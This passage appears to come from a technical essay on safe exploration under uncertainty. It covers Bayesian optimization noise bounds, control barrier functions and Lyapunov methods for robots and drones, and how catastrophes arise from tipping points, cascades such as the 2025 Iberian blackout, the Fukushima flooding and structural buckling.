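Recent work has relaxed some of the assumptions about measurement error. The standard bounds assume that very large errors are extremely rare and that errors are about the same size for every action. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, point out that these assumptions often fail, for instance for radar and for many machines whose readings become noisier at some settings.

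Tokmak and colleagues replace the standard bounds with the largest of many random errors, which the computer draws from a model of the noise before each update. The number of draws follows from the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule, with ν as the highest acceptable probability that a real error exceeds the bound. They set ν at 0.1 and required 99.9% confidence across all trials combined. For a single safety function, this takes 71 draws at the first trial and 171 at the two-hundredth.

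In a small synthetic test with occasional very large errors, the standard bounds led to unsafe trials and the new ones did not. The comparison somewhat favored the new method, because the standard method's noise setting was far too low. The new method also tuned a simulated robot arm for 200 trials without breaking its safety limit. But with ν at 0.1, the algorithm is only guaranteed to be safe with a probability of at least 90%, which is far too low when a failure would be catastrophic. Lowering ν to one in a million would take about 7.4 million draws for the first trial. A computer can produce these with little computation, but the bound would then depend on how well the noise model describes errors that almost never occur.

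The learner's movements can also be random. SafeMDP assumes that each action leads where the learner expects, but a rover may skid on sand. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* requires every place where an action might end to be safe and to have a way back that still works if the robot slips again. In its simulations, a robot crossed areas with hidden hazards while moving in the intended direction only 35% of the time. It reached its goal in all 80 runs without entering an unsafe area. With an older method that ignored slipping, the robot entered an unsafe area in 65% of runs. By the 3/n rule, 80 runs without a failure are still consistent with a risk of nearly 4% per run.

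The results were weaker when the robot could be anywhere in a continuous space instead of on a grid. To keep the calculation manageable, the designers stopped requiring a guaranteed way back. The robot then entered an unsafe area in 6.8% of 425 runs, compared with about half of runs for the older method. The designers blame most of these failures on poorly chosen settings for the statistical model.

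A simulated robot arm also had to push its way across a table of identical-looking containers with different weights, where tipping one by more than about 18° counted as unsafe. The arm exceeded the limit in two of 55 runs when the algorithm assumed a small amount of randomness. It never did so when the algorithm assumed slightly more, but it reached the other side less often. A real arm got past weighted crisp tubes in two arrangements without tipping any too far.

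The tipping angle alone would have been a poor safety function for this task, because a container doesn't tip until the arm touches it. The designers added a term that rises as the arm approaches a container, so that the safety function would change more regularly. This gave the algorithm something to measure before contact, but they could add it only because they already knew the danger came from touching the containers.

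## The case from control theory for staying away from a known boundary

A driver heading towards a wall knows where the harm is, but may not know how well the car will brake. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, mostly treats problems of this kind, where the boundary is known but the dynamics (how the system moves in response to commands) are uncertain. Engineers write the safety function themselves and use a model of the dynamics to work out which commands keep the system safe. SafeOpt, by contrast, has to find the boundary by testing actions closer and closer to it.

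The harm can then be abrupt without causing much trouble. A rover is undamaged one centimetre before the edge of a crater and lost one centimetre past it, but its distance from the edge changes smoothly because its motors limit its speed. Engineers use that distance as the safety function, so they need only the rover's motion to be smooth.

### A speed limit that falls with distance

The usual tool is a control barrier function. This is a function h(x) of the system's state x (its position, speed and so on), with h(x) ≥ 0 wherever the system is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s: a system stays in the safe set if and only if h is never falling at the boundary. The theorem gives a controller no guidance before it gets there. Some later methods did not let h fall anywhere, which is safe but would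 prevent a car from approaching a wall at all. The modern rule lets h fall, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses.

For a car approaching a wall, let h be the distance in metres. The distance shrinks at the car's speed, so the rule limits the speed to γ times the distance. If γ is 0.5 per second, the car may travel at 5 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres, and at 1 metre per second at a distance of 2 metres. A car that starts 10 metres away and always drives at the limit is 3.7 metres from the wall after two seconds and 7 centimetres away after ten, and it never reaches the wall.

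Engineers usually apply the rule through a safety filter, a program that sits between the main controller and the machine. The filter makes the smallest change to each command that satisfies the rule. At 10 metres, it leaves a command of 3 metres per second unchanged and reduces a command of 8 to 5. The main controller can be anything, including a learned program that has no safety rules of its own. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) develops the method with cars in mind. It combines safety and performance goals in one calculation that the controller repeats as the car drives.

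The simple rule doesn't account for the limits on how quickly a real car can change speed. On a slippery road, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 metres per second squared. The rule allows 10 metres per second at 20 metres from the wall, but the car needs 25 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall at about 4.5 metres per second.

Ames and colleagues describe a remedy, which is to build the safe set from an evasive manoeuvre. The designer picks a manoeuvre such as hard braking and defines h as the smallest distance to the wall that would occur during it. If d is the present distance, v the speed and a the braking strength, then

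h = d − v²/2a.

If a is 2, the car can travel at up to 6.3 metres per second when it is 10 metres away and 2.8 when it is 2 metres away, so the speeds of 5 and 1 in the first example are still safe. Every state with h ≥ 0 now has a known way to stay safe, provided the designer has not overestimated a.

The rule also helps the system recover from small errors. If an error pushes the system slightly outside the safe set, h is negative and the rule requires h to rise, which brings the system back. This helps only if the system survives the crossing, so when crossing would be catastrophic, the designer has to place the boundary h = 0 some distance short of the actual harm.

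### Where continuity enters

The guarantee requires several kinds of smoothness. The function h must be differentiable, so that it has a rate of change to limit, and its slope must not be zero at the boundary. The dynamics and the controller must be locally Lipschitz, which means that every state has a neighbourhood with a finite Lipschitz constant. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, worked out when the filter's commands are locally Lipschitz.

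If the controller acts continuously, nobody needs to know the Lipschitz constants, as long as they exist. This is a much weaker requirement than SafeOpt's. But a computer updates its commands at intervals and holds each one fixed in between, so the size of the constants matters again.

Suppose the car near the wall can change speed instantly, but its computer updates the speed only once a second. At 10 metres from the wall, the computer sets the speed to 5 metres per second. A second later, just before the next update, the car is 5 metres away and still moving at 5 metres per second, twice the limit at that distance. It never hits the wall, because it covers only half the remaining distance between updates. If the computer updated every three seconds, the car would hit the wall after two seconds.

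In *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) calculated how much extra margin the rule needs to cover the time between updates. Their simplest margin is the product of a Lipschitz constant, the time between updates and the fastest rate at which the state can change. They compared several margins for a simulated vehicle steering around an obstacle with a radius of 10 units. The table gives the width, measured in h, of the strip around the obstacle that each margin may, at best, put out of bounds.

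| Time between updates | Older exponential margin | Simple product | Margin based on how h curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 s | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 s | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

All three margins are valid, and all are applied to the same vehicle. The older one allows for errors that grow exponentially between updates, which makes it useless when updates are a tenth of a second apart. The last one limits how far h can bend away from a straight line between updates. That bend is proportional to the square of the interval, so updating ten times as often shrinks the strip a hundredfold. When Breeden and colleagues added a second obstacle that left a corridor 0.3 units wide, the vehicle got through with the last kind of margin but stopped with the others.

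Some of the smoothness assumptions can be relaxed. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) requires the barrier function h to be continuous but not differentiable, and adds a fixed margin to keep the system safe between updates. The need for known constants is harder to avoid. *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021) deals with systems whose dynamics are unknown, yet assumes that the designer knows the Lipschitz constants of those dynamics. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) note in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that such bounds are a common assumption in control and can come from detailed simulations or physical knowledge, as with the heated water tank.

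### Lyapunov functions and learned models

Control engineers also use an older tool, the Lyapunov function, to show that a system will settle at a goal. A Lyapunov function v is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, v is often the energy. If every step lowers v, the system moves toward the goal like a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Suppose v falls at every step from any state where v is between zero and some level c. Then a system that starts in that region, called a region of attraction, stays there and reaches the goal. This guarantees safety if the whole region is safe, but it is stricter than a barrier function because v can never rise, whereas a barrier function restricts the system only as it nears the boundary.

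*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combines Lyapunov functions with a learned model of the dynamics. The learner starts with a rough physical model and a controller that works close to the goal. A Gaussian process estimates the error in the physical model and how uncertain that estimate is. The learner then looks for the largest region in which the Lyapunov function v falls at every step, even under the most pessimistic prediction consistent with the data.

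The learner cannot check every state in a continuous region, so it checks a grid and relies on Lipschitz continuity for the states in between. If the change in v can differ by at most 10 per unit of distance, and every state lies within 0.01 units of a grid point, then a fall of more than 0.1 at every grid point guarantees that v also falls at the states in between. Like SafeOpt, the learner then enlarges the region by collecting data where the model's predictions are least certain, but it tries an action only if the next state is sure to lie inside the region.

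Berkenkamp and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a weak motor had to balance upright. The initial model used a mass that was too low and left out friction. After 50 measurements the learner had a much larger region of attraction and a better controller, and the pendulum had never fallen. As in most work with SafeOpt, they replaced the theoretical error bounds with two standard deviations.

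Here the learner still explores in small certified steps, but it explores the dynamics, and the designer has already defined failure. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization*, leave even less to the learner. The designer supplies h, and the learner tunes settings such as γ to improve performance. In one of their examples, a larger γ let a vehicle pass closer to an obstacle and track its target more efficiently. They warn that shortcuts taken to solve the filter's equations quickly enough can make the filter unsafe.

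### Drones in wind and a robot that jumps

A filter that relies on a fixed model can fail when conditions change suddenly. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) gave a small drone 250,000 candidate models, each with a different sideways force from wind or a load. At every update, the filter applies the barrier rule using the model that best predicted the last three movements.

A drone flew past an upright cylinder while a fan pushed it towards the obstacle. With the adaptive filter, h stayed at or above zero in all eight flights, but when the same filter used a fixed model, h fell below zero in six of eight. In a separate hovering test, the drone with the fixed model crashed after about eight seconds, while the adaptive one hovered for more than twice as long. The difference between the filters is clear, but eight flights without a failure are compatible with a failure risk of up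 to 31% per flight.

The filter has time to adapt because a gust changes the force on the drone abruptly, while the drone's position changes gradually. If the wind suddenly adds 2 metres per second squared of acceleration, the drone moves only about 4 millimetres off course in 0.06 seconds, the time that three movements take. The safety function can therefore stay smooth when the dynamics change abruptly, as long as the change acts through a force.

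AL-Sunni and colleagues also simulated a drone with an unknown load that had to pass through five gates in wind that kept reversing. Their filter succeeded from all 26 starting points, while three other adaptive filters succeeded from 62%, 62% and 88% of them. A filter designed for the worst possible wind avoided the obstacles only because it flew the drone out of the arena within 0.35 seconds, and the drone never returned. Every collision under the other adaptive filters happened after the drone reached a state where no command within its rotors' limits satisfied the rule, so the program passed on the unfiltered command.

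The new filter's guarantee has the same weakness, since it holds only while a permissible command exists. It also requires that at least one of the models in use not overestimate safety. In the real flights, the filter used only the best-fitting model, which might have overestimated it.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, did not use a written model of the dynamics. Their four-legged robot had to jump across a 25-centimetre gap, land and stay upright. One neural network learned from simulated trials which states the robot could still succeed from, while a second learned to push the robot in the most harmful way. In 1,000 simulated tests with pushes of up to 30 newtons, the resulting filter succeeded 86.9% of the time. A filter designed only to avoid failure succeeded 0.7% of the time, because it usually failed to get the robot across. The new filter also got a real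 robot across the gap.

Oh and colleagues prove that the method is safe if the network's values are exact, but note that the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to learned values. With learned values, the method failed 13% of the time. The robot was trained in a simulator, where it could fall as often as necessary. Simulated training avoids the problem of safe exploration only if the simulator is accurate about the falls that matter.

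### Ice, impacts and faulty sensors

Some changes make the safety function jump. Suppose a car is doing 10 metres per second, 12 metres from a wall, on a road where it can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 6.25 metres to stop, so the safety function h = d − v²/2a is 5.75. Then its tyres reach ice, where it can brake at only 2 metres per second squared. It now needs 25 metres, and h is −13. The car has hardly moved, but it can no longer stop in time, and it will hit the wall at about 7 metres per second even if it brakes as hard as it can.

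AL-Sunni and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption. For systems in which commands act on the safety function with a delay, as brakes act on distance, their theorem assumes that a change in the dynamics does not by itself make the system break the rule. Their adaptive filter could identify the ice within a few updates, but by then no command would save the car.

Impacts cause jumps in the state. When a walking robot's foot hits the ground, its joint positions stay the same but their speeds change almost instantly, so any safety function that depends on speed can jump too. Dry friction also causes sudden changes. A heavy box stays still as the push on it increases, then suddenly slides. In the standard model, the friction force reverses abruptly when the direction of sliding does, so the dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant there.

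Sensor faults undermine the method differently, because the filter applies the rule to the measured state. If the distance sensor on the car near the wall always reads 2 metres too high, the simple rule with γ at 0.5 lets the car hit the wall at 1 metre per second. An engineer who knows the largest possible error can subtract it from h. But if the sensor sticks at 10 metres, the rule allows 5 metres per second all the way to the wall. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the learner can observe the full state. AL-Sunni and colleagues tracked their drone with a motion-capture system, which few machines have outside a laboratory.

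### Planning for jumps

Engineers call a system hybrid if it alternates between smooth motion and sudden jumps. Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues (2026) design safety filters for such systems in *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems*, using the example of a pendulum that swings into a wall. Their model must specify the states in which the system moves smoothly, how it moves there, the states in which it jumps, and where each jump can take it. The filter applies a barrier rule during smooth motion, and at a jump it checks that every state the system could land in is safe. In the example, the controller can set both the force on the pendulum and how much speed it keeps when it bounces, although few real machines have that second control.

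A switch in the dynamics needs a similar check. *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees* (2025) requires the safety function for the new conditions to be at least zero when those conditions begin. For the car, this means that its stopping distance on ice, v²/2a, where a is the braking strength on ice, must be no more than 12 metres when it reaches the ice. It must therefore slow to 6.9 metres per second or less while it is still on the dry road.

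To do that, the controller needs the location of the ice's edge. If it has this, the car can safely travel at 25.6 metres per second when it is 50 metres from the wall, because it has 38 metres of dry road to brake on. If the ice could begin anywhere, the car can go no faster than 14.1 metres per second, the limit if it were already on ice. If the designer never considered ice, the filter will allow up to 28.3 metres per second, and at that speed the car will crash if there is any ice on the way.

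Walking robots show that good information about sudden changes can help a controller avoid failure. Ames and colleagues describe a two-legged robot that had to cross stepping stones, where missing a stone by a few centimetres would cause a fall. The foot has to be over the stone only at the instant it lands, when it is too late to correct the step. The designers therefore constrained the whole step by keeping the moving foot inside one imaginary circle and outside another, placed so that any path between them ends on the stone. In simulation, the robot crossed stones set at varying distances, but it had to know where the next stone was before it took the step.

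*Compositional Construction of Barrier Functions for Switched Impulsive Systems* (2024) assumes a switching schedule fixed in advance and a minimum time between jumps. Without that minimum, a model can produce infinitely many jumps in a finite time, as an idealised bouncing ball does before it comes to rest. *Learning Robust Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Uncertain Systems* (2021) learns the barrier functions, but describes the system by the same four things as Jirwankar and colleagues. A learner could estimate how much speed a pendulum loses at a wall by letting it hit the wall gently a few times. It can't do this for a jump that destroys the machine, so it needs another source for that information.

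## The case that catastrophe arrives as a cliff

A system can jump even when nothing acts on it suddenly. The ice and walls in the control engineers' examples interrupt an otherwise smooth motion, but a smooth equation can also produce a jump by itself. The simplest example is

dx/dt = −(x² + λ),

where x is the state of the system, dx/dt is the rate at which it changes, and λ is a condition that someone slowly alters.

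### A stable state that disappears

Suppose λ is −0.25. Then x stops changing at two values, 0.5 and −0.5. If a disturbance raises x to 0.6, dx/dt is −0.11 and x falls back. If it lowers x to 0.4, dx/dt is 0.09 and x rises again, so 0.5 is a stable state. The other value, −0.5, is a point of no return, because x keeps falling from anywhere below it.

For any negative λ, the stable state is at √|λ| and the point of no return at −√|λ|. As λ rises to zero, the two meet and disappear. Once λ is above zero, dx/dt is always negative, and x falls until something outside the equation stops it. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most studied kind of tipping point.

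The stable state also changes faster with λ as the fold approaches. It falls at a rate of 1/(2√|λ|) per unit of λ, which is 0.5 at λ = −1, 5 at −0.01 and 50 at −0.0001. Whatever Lipschitz constant a learner assumes, the slope exceeds it before the fold, even though the equation is smooth.

Suppose harm begins at x = −1 and the learner uses x as its safety function. At λ = −1, it measures x = 1, a margin of 2. If it uses the current slope of 0.5 as L, SafeOpt's rule certifies a step of 4, although the fold is 1 away. At λ = −0.01, the slope is 5 and the margin is 1.1, so the certified step is 0.22, which is 22 times the distance to the fold. As the slope grows, the certified step shrinks more slowly than the distance to the fold.

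The fall can be slow at first. Just past the fold, x takes about π/√λ units of time to pass through the region around zero, which is 31 units at λ = 0.01 and 314 at 0.0001. A learner could overshoot the fold and see almost no change for a long time. Hastings and colleagues point out that this delay can also help, because quick action may still rescue an ecosystem, such as a coral reef, that has already passed its tipping point. *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a tipping point as one beyond which a tiny further change in a condition makes a large difference to the state within a stated period of observation.

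### Why going back is not enough

The fold equation doesn't show where the system ends up. Fang and colleagues use a fuller one, which without its random disturbances is

dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ,

where φ is the condition that changes. It gives a rough picture of a shallow lake. Water plants hold down the mud and keep the water clear. Fertiliser from nearby farms feeds algae, which cloud the water and shade the plants. If the plants die, the mud comes loose and the water gets cloudier still. Let x be near 1 when the lake is clear and near −1 when it is murky, and let φ fall as more fertiliser runs in.

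In a clear lake, x falls from 1 to 0.63 as φ falls from 0 to −0.38. At about φ = −0.385, the clear state disappears and x drops from 0.58 to −1.15. Raising φ back to −0.38 doesn't clear the water, because the murky state is also stable there. Even at φ = 0, x is still −1. The lake clears only when φ reaches about +0.385, where the murky state disappears.

This dependence on the system's history is called hysteresis. In the lake, it arises because the plants that kept the water clear have gone, and the murky water stops them from growing back. A learner that goes one step too far can therefore reverse the step and still not recover the previous state. SafeMDP's rule about always having a way back would protect the learner only if it knew in advance that reversing the step would not be enough.

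People could not quickly undo the collapse of cod off Newfoundland. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had fallen to a few per cent of its former size, and did not end the ban until 2024. In the 1980s, officials had estimated the stock partly from how many fish the trawlers caught per hour. This figure stayed high because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals, which the trawlers could still find. Research surveys that sampled the whole area gave lower and more accurate estimates. It is less certain whether the cod passed a fold, because hysteresis would explain the slow recovery, but so might cold water and continued smaller-scale fishing.

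### Thresholds in speed, and thresholds blurred by chance

Some systems survive a slow change but collapse when the same change happens quickly. Hastings and colleagues call this rate-induced tipping. Suppose a system follows dx/dt = 1 − (x − s)², where s is the condition that someone changes. For every fixed s there is a stable state at x = s + 1. Now let s rise at a steady rate r, and write y for x − s. Then

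dy/dt = −(y² + r − 1),

which is the fold equation again, with r − 1 in place of λ. The system keeps up with the change if r is below 1 and falls behind for good if r is above 1. A learner could raise s slowly through its whole range, find every level safe, and then lose the system by covering the same range too fast. In a simple climate model that Fang and colleagues use as an illustration, the simulated climate kept up when a rate setting was 0.16 and collapsed when it was 0.18.

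Random disturbances can push a system past its point of no return before the stable state disappears, which blurs the threshold much as differences between people blur the lethal dose of a poison. According to Hastings and colleagues, the logarithm of the average time this takes grows in proportion to the height of the barrier the system has to cross, divided by the strength of the noise. In the fold equation, the barrier's height is (4/3)|λ|^1.5.

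Suppose the noise typically moves x by about 0.1. The average wait for a collapse is then roughly 110 million units of time at λ = −0.25, 40,000 at −0.16 and 380 at −0.09. A learner that spends 1,000 units of time at each level will almost certainly see no collapse at −0.25, but has about a 2.5% chance of seeing one at −0.16 and a 93% chance at −0.09. The risk is now a smooth function of λ, as the gradual view predicts, but a learner that saw no collapse at the first two levels could infer very little about the risk at the third.

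### One flood and several barriers

In nuclear engineering, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "cliff edge effect" as severely abnormal conditions that arise when a small deviation in a parameter or input abruptly moves a facility from one status to another. *Development of Seismic Countermeasures Against Cliff Edges for Enhancement of Comprehensive Safety* (Takada, Itoi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a building on flexible supports that protect it from earthquakes. The building can sway safely until it hits the wall around it.

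Nuclear plants have several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth, so that no single failure causes a disaster. The chance of every layer failing is the product of their individual chances only if the layers fail independently. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, 12 of 13 backup generators failed on the same afternoon. If each had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would be about one in 85 billion.

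The IAEA's *Fukushima Daiichi Accident* reports that an earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut all outside power to the plant. The three running reactors shut down automatically and the backup diesel generators started, as designed. The fuel still produced heat, so the cooling systems still needed power. The sea defences were designed for a tsunami of 5.5 metres, and they kept out the first wave, which arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake and was 4 to 5 metres high. The next wave came ten minutes later and was 14 to 15 metres high.

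The seawall was 10 metres high, according to Tokai University (2025). TEPCO, the company that ran the plant, reports that the seawater pumps stood 4 metres above the reference sea level, the main buildings of Units 1 to 4 at 10 metres, and Units 5 and 6 at 13 metres. The second wave flooded the pumps that cooled many of the generators, as well as the generators or their electrical connections. Five of the six units lost all alternating-current power. The fuel in three reactors melted, and hydrogen explosions followed.

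The same tsunami hit three other nuclear plants. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, compare the damage.

| Plant | Tsunami height | Site height | Outside power lines lost | Diesel generators damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13 m | 14.8 m | 4 of 5 | 2 of 8 |
| Fukushima Daiichi | 13 m | 10–13 m | 6 of 6 | 12 of 13 |
| Fukushima Daini | 9 m | 12 m | 3 of 4 | 9 of 12 |
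| Tokai Daini | 5 m | 8 m | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Onagawa met a wave about as high as the one at Fukushima Daiichi, but its site was a few metres higher and most of its generators survived. Site height doesn't fully explain the difference, because Fukushima Daini lost nine generators on ground higher than the estimated wave. The three surviving plants all kept some power. Counting both power lines and generators, Onagawa had seven sources left, Fukushima Daini four and Tokai Daini two. Operators safely shut down all the running reactors at these plants. Fukushima Daiichi had one working generator, at Unit 6.

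The amount of radiation released would have been a poor safety function here, since it was zero at three plants that had lost most or all of their outside power lines and some of their generators. The number of working power sources was more informative, but at Fukushima Daiichi most of them failed together. The height of the equipment above the water was better still, because it changes smoothly with the water level and anyone can measure it without a flood. But knowing this height helps protect a plant only if the designers also know how high the water can rise, and a controller can't slow a tsunami the way it can slow a car near a wall.

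The designers' estimate of that height was wrong. Takada and colleagues report that seismologists had relied on about 300 years of records and did not expect an earthquake above magnitude 8.5 in the region. Past tsunamis had reached around 20 metres farther north but much less near the plant, which made the site look safer than it was. Takada and colleagues call this a knowledge-oriented cliff edge, a place where the evidence behind a model runs out and its predictions may fail.

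Other evidence was available. Synolakis and Kânoğlu point to a 1974 catalogue that listed a very strong tsunami near Sendai in 869, caused by an earthquake of about magnitude 8.6. In 2004, another tsunami flooded the pumps of a nuclear plant in India, which shut down safely. TEPCO itself had calculated higher waves for Fukushima before the accident, and the International Business Times quotes the IAEA's finding that the company took no interim measures in response.

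### Failures that cause further failures

The generators at Fukushima failed together because one flood reached them all. In a cascade, by contrast, parts of a system fail one after another because each failure adds to the strain on the rest. On 28 April 2025, a cascade cut off electricity throughout continental Spain and Portugal. Digital Substation, a trade site, reports that Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of demand and Portugal lost 5,900. Restoring the supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

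The cause was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage on a grid. Many generators lower it by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and equipment without doing useful work. If the voltage rises too far, automatic protection disconnects a power plant to prevent damage. The plant then stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its output become less loaded. Both effects raise the voltage for the remaining plants.

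ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, set up an official panel to investigate the blackout. The panel's report, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), gives most of the sequence below. The figures for the first minute come from Enlit, an energy publication, and the last event comes from ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025).

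| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar plants disconnect (208 MW), and net demand rises by 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The Spanish and Portuguese grid falls out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
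| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link stops exporting to France |

Each of the three large losses was bigger than the one before. The second came 19 seconds after the first, and the third about a second later. According to the panel's earlier report, cited in Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, overvoltage protection caused some of the disconnections in the third group, but the cause of most was unknown. The final report still identifies a cascade of overvoltage disconnections as the central event.

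The operators' safeguards did not suit a blackout caused by high voltage. Shunt reactors can absorb reactive power, but about 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was not connected at 12:32, and staff had to switch the reactors by hand. Automatic systems disconnected customers, which is the usual remedy when a grid has too little generation. Disconnecting them could not stop this blackout, because cutting demand lightens the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the first of its kind on the continental grid, so a learner that had studied every earlier blackout there would not have found an example.

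The voltage on the 400-kilovolt network gave little indication of how close the grid was to collapse. It was 417.9 kilovolts in Granada when the first large group of plants disconnected, and the last readings in Badajoz before the second group disconnected were between 429.9 and 434.0, all below Spain's upper limit of 435. But the protection in Granada responded to voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of a transformer. The research institute EPRI explains that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side caused excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side, where protection then disconnected plants. Operators would have learned more from measurements on the 220-kilovolt side.

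Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, suggests two other measures. One is how fast the voltage changes, which showed instability on 22 and 24 April and on the morning of the blackout, when a plot of the voltage itself was hard to interpret. The other is how much more generation the grid could lose before its voltage became uncontrollable. In a simulation of conditions at 12:30, this margin was 1,268 megawatts at one substation. The first two large losses came to 1,082 megawatts, and the third took the total well past the margin.

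Rouco also calculated that the margin would have been 2,758 megawatts with the mix of power plants that ran two days later, when five gas-fired units were connected in Andalusia. It would have been 2,964 megawatts if the operators had undone the switching they carried out between 12:00 and 12:30. They had connected extra lines to calm swings in power between Spain and the rest of Europe, which worked but raised the voltage. Endesa and Iberdrola, two Spanish utilities with an interest in who is blamed, commissioned this analysis and supplied the data. The official panel found no single cause, and it listed conventional power plants that did too little to help control voltage among the factors. A learner would still need a quantity like this margin, but computing it requires a detailed model of the grid.

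### How feedback undoes the smoothing

The harm from a poison increases gradually with the dose because individuals differ, and the harm from a rise in voltage should also increase gradually because power plants differ. Suppose 1,000 small plants have protection settings spaced 0.01 kilovolts apart. Ten plants disconnect if the voltage rises 0.1 kilovolts above the lowest setting, and twenty disconnect if it rises 0.2 kilovolts above it.

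Now suppose each disconnection raises the voltage for the others by 0.005 kilovolts. The first ten add 0.05 kilovolts, which disconnects five more plants, and these disconnect two or three more. The total approaches 20. In general, if each failure causes g further failures on average, n initial failures lead to a total of

n / (1 − g),

as long as g is below 1 and the system is large enough. Here g is 0.5. If each disconnection adds 0.009 kilovolts, g is 0.9 and 100 plants disconnect. If each adds 0.01, g is 1 and all 1,000 do. The settings are as varied as before, but a change of 0.001 kilovolts in the effect of each disconnection makes the difference between losing a tenth of the plants and losing all of them.

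A learner that tested one plant at a time would miss this, because g describes the connections between plants. A learner that observed small cascades could estimate g, since an average of ten failures per cascade, counting the first, means that g is 0.9. But it would need to see many cascades under the same conditions, and on the day of the blackout conditions changed within seconds.

Ecological cascades can be much slower. Hastings and colleagues cite a study of the western Baltic Sea in which small prey fish replaced large predators as the dominant fish, first in the open sea and later towards the mainland. They note that when one part of a connected system collapses, the next part may stay in its old state for a long time before it collapses too. Someone watching only the next part would see nothing wrong during the delay, although the cause of its collapse had already occurred.

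### Structures that buckle

A slender column can carry a growing load with hardly any visible change and then suddenly bend sideways. For a perfectly straight column with hinged ends, this happens at a load of

P = π²EI / ℓ²,

where E is the stiffness of the material, I measures how strongly the shape of the cross-section resists bending, and ℓ is the column's length. A steel rod 2 metres long and 20 millimetres thick buckles at about 3.9 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 400 kilograms. The stress in the steel is then only about a twentieth of what would permanently deform it, and the rod has shortened by 0.12 millimetres. An engineer who watched either figure would conclude that the rod had plenty of strength left.

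The sideways bend is far more informative. No real rod is perfectly straight, and the load multiplies the rod's initial bend by 1/(1 − P/P₀), where P is now the actual load and P₀ the buckling load. An initial bend of 1 millimetre becomes 2 millimetres at half the buckling load, 5 at 80% and 10 at 90%. An engineer can estimate the buckling load without reaching it, because one divided by the bend falls in a straight line as the load rises, from 0.5 at half the buckling load to 0.2 at 80%. Extending that line to zero gives P₀.

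Thin curved shells, such as the walls of a fuel tank, are less forgiving because they lose stiffness as they start to buckle. In a simplified model, the forces balance when

(1 − p)x − x² = ε,

where p is the load as a fraction of what a perfect shell could carry, x is how far the wall has moved, and ε is the size of a flaw in its shape. The left-hand side can't exceed (1 − p)²/4, so no balance is possible once p is greater than 1 − 2√ε. This is another fold. A flaw of 0.0001 reduces the greatest load the shell can carry by 2%, and a flaw of 0.01 reduces it by 20%.

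The boundary is therefore very sensitive to small flaws. Its position changes with the square root of the flaw, which has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero. Better workmanship also makes the collapse harder to see coming. Just before the collapse, x equals √ε, so the wall moves by 0.1 with the larger flaw but only 0.01 with the smaller one. In laboratory tests, thin metal cylinders have often buckled at less than half the load calculated for a perfect one. Engineers now reduce the calculated load by a factor drawn from such tests, where destroying the cylinders was acceptable.

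The Quebec Bridge in Canada collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers. Its engineers had underestimated the bridge's own weight when calculating the stresses, and compression members near the base buckled. Inspectors had noticed these members bending in the preceding weeks, and the bend in one grew from about 19 to 57 millimetres in roughly a week. Work continued while the engineers disagreed about whether the members had been bent before installation.

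### Collapses that may not be tipping points

Some well-known collapses may not be folds. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent studies which found that several widely accepted regime shifts (abrupt, lasting changes in a system's state) in ecology and climate science may not be true critical transitions. This weakens the argument that sudden ecological changes generally come from a disappearing stable state, but it doesn't cast doubt on the mathematics of the fold or on failures such as buckling that engineers can reproduce.

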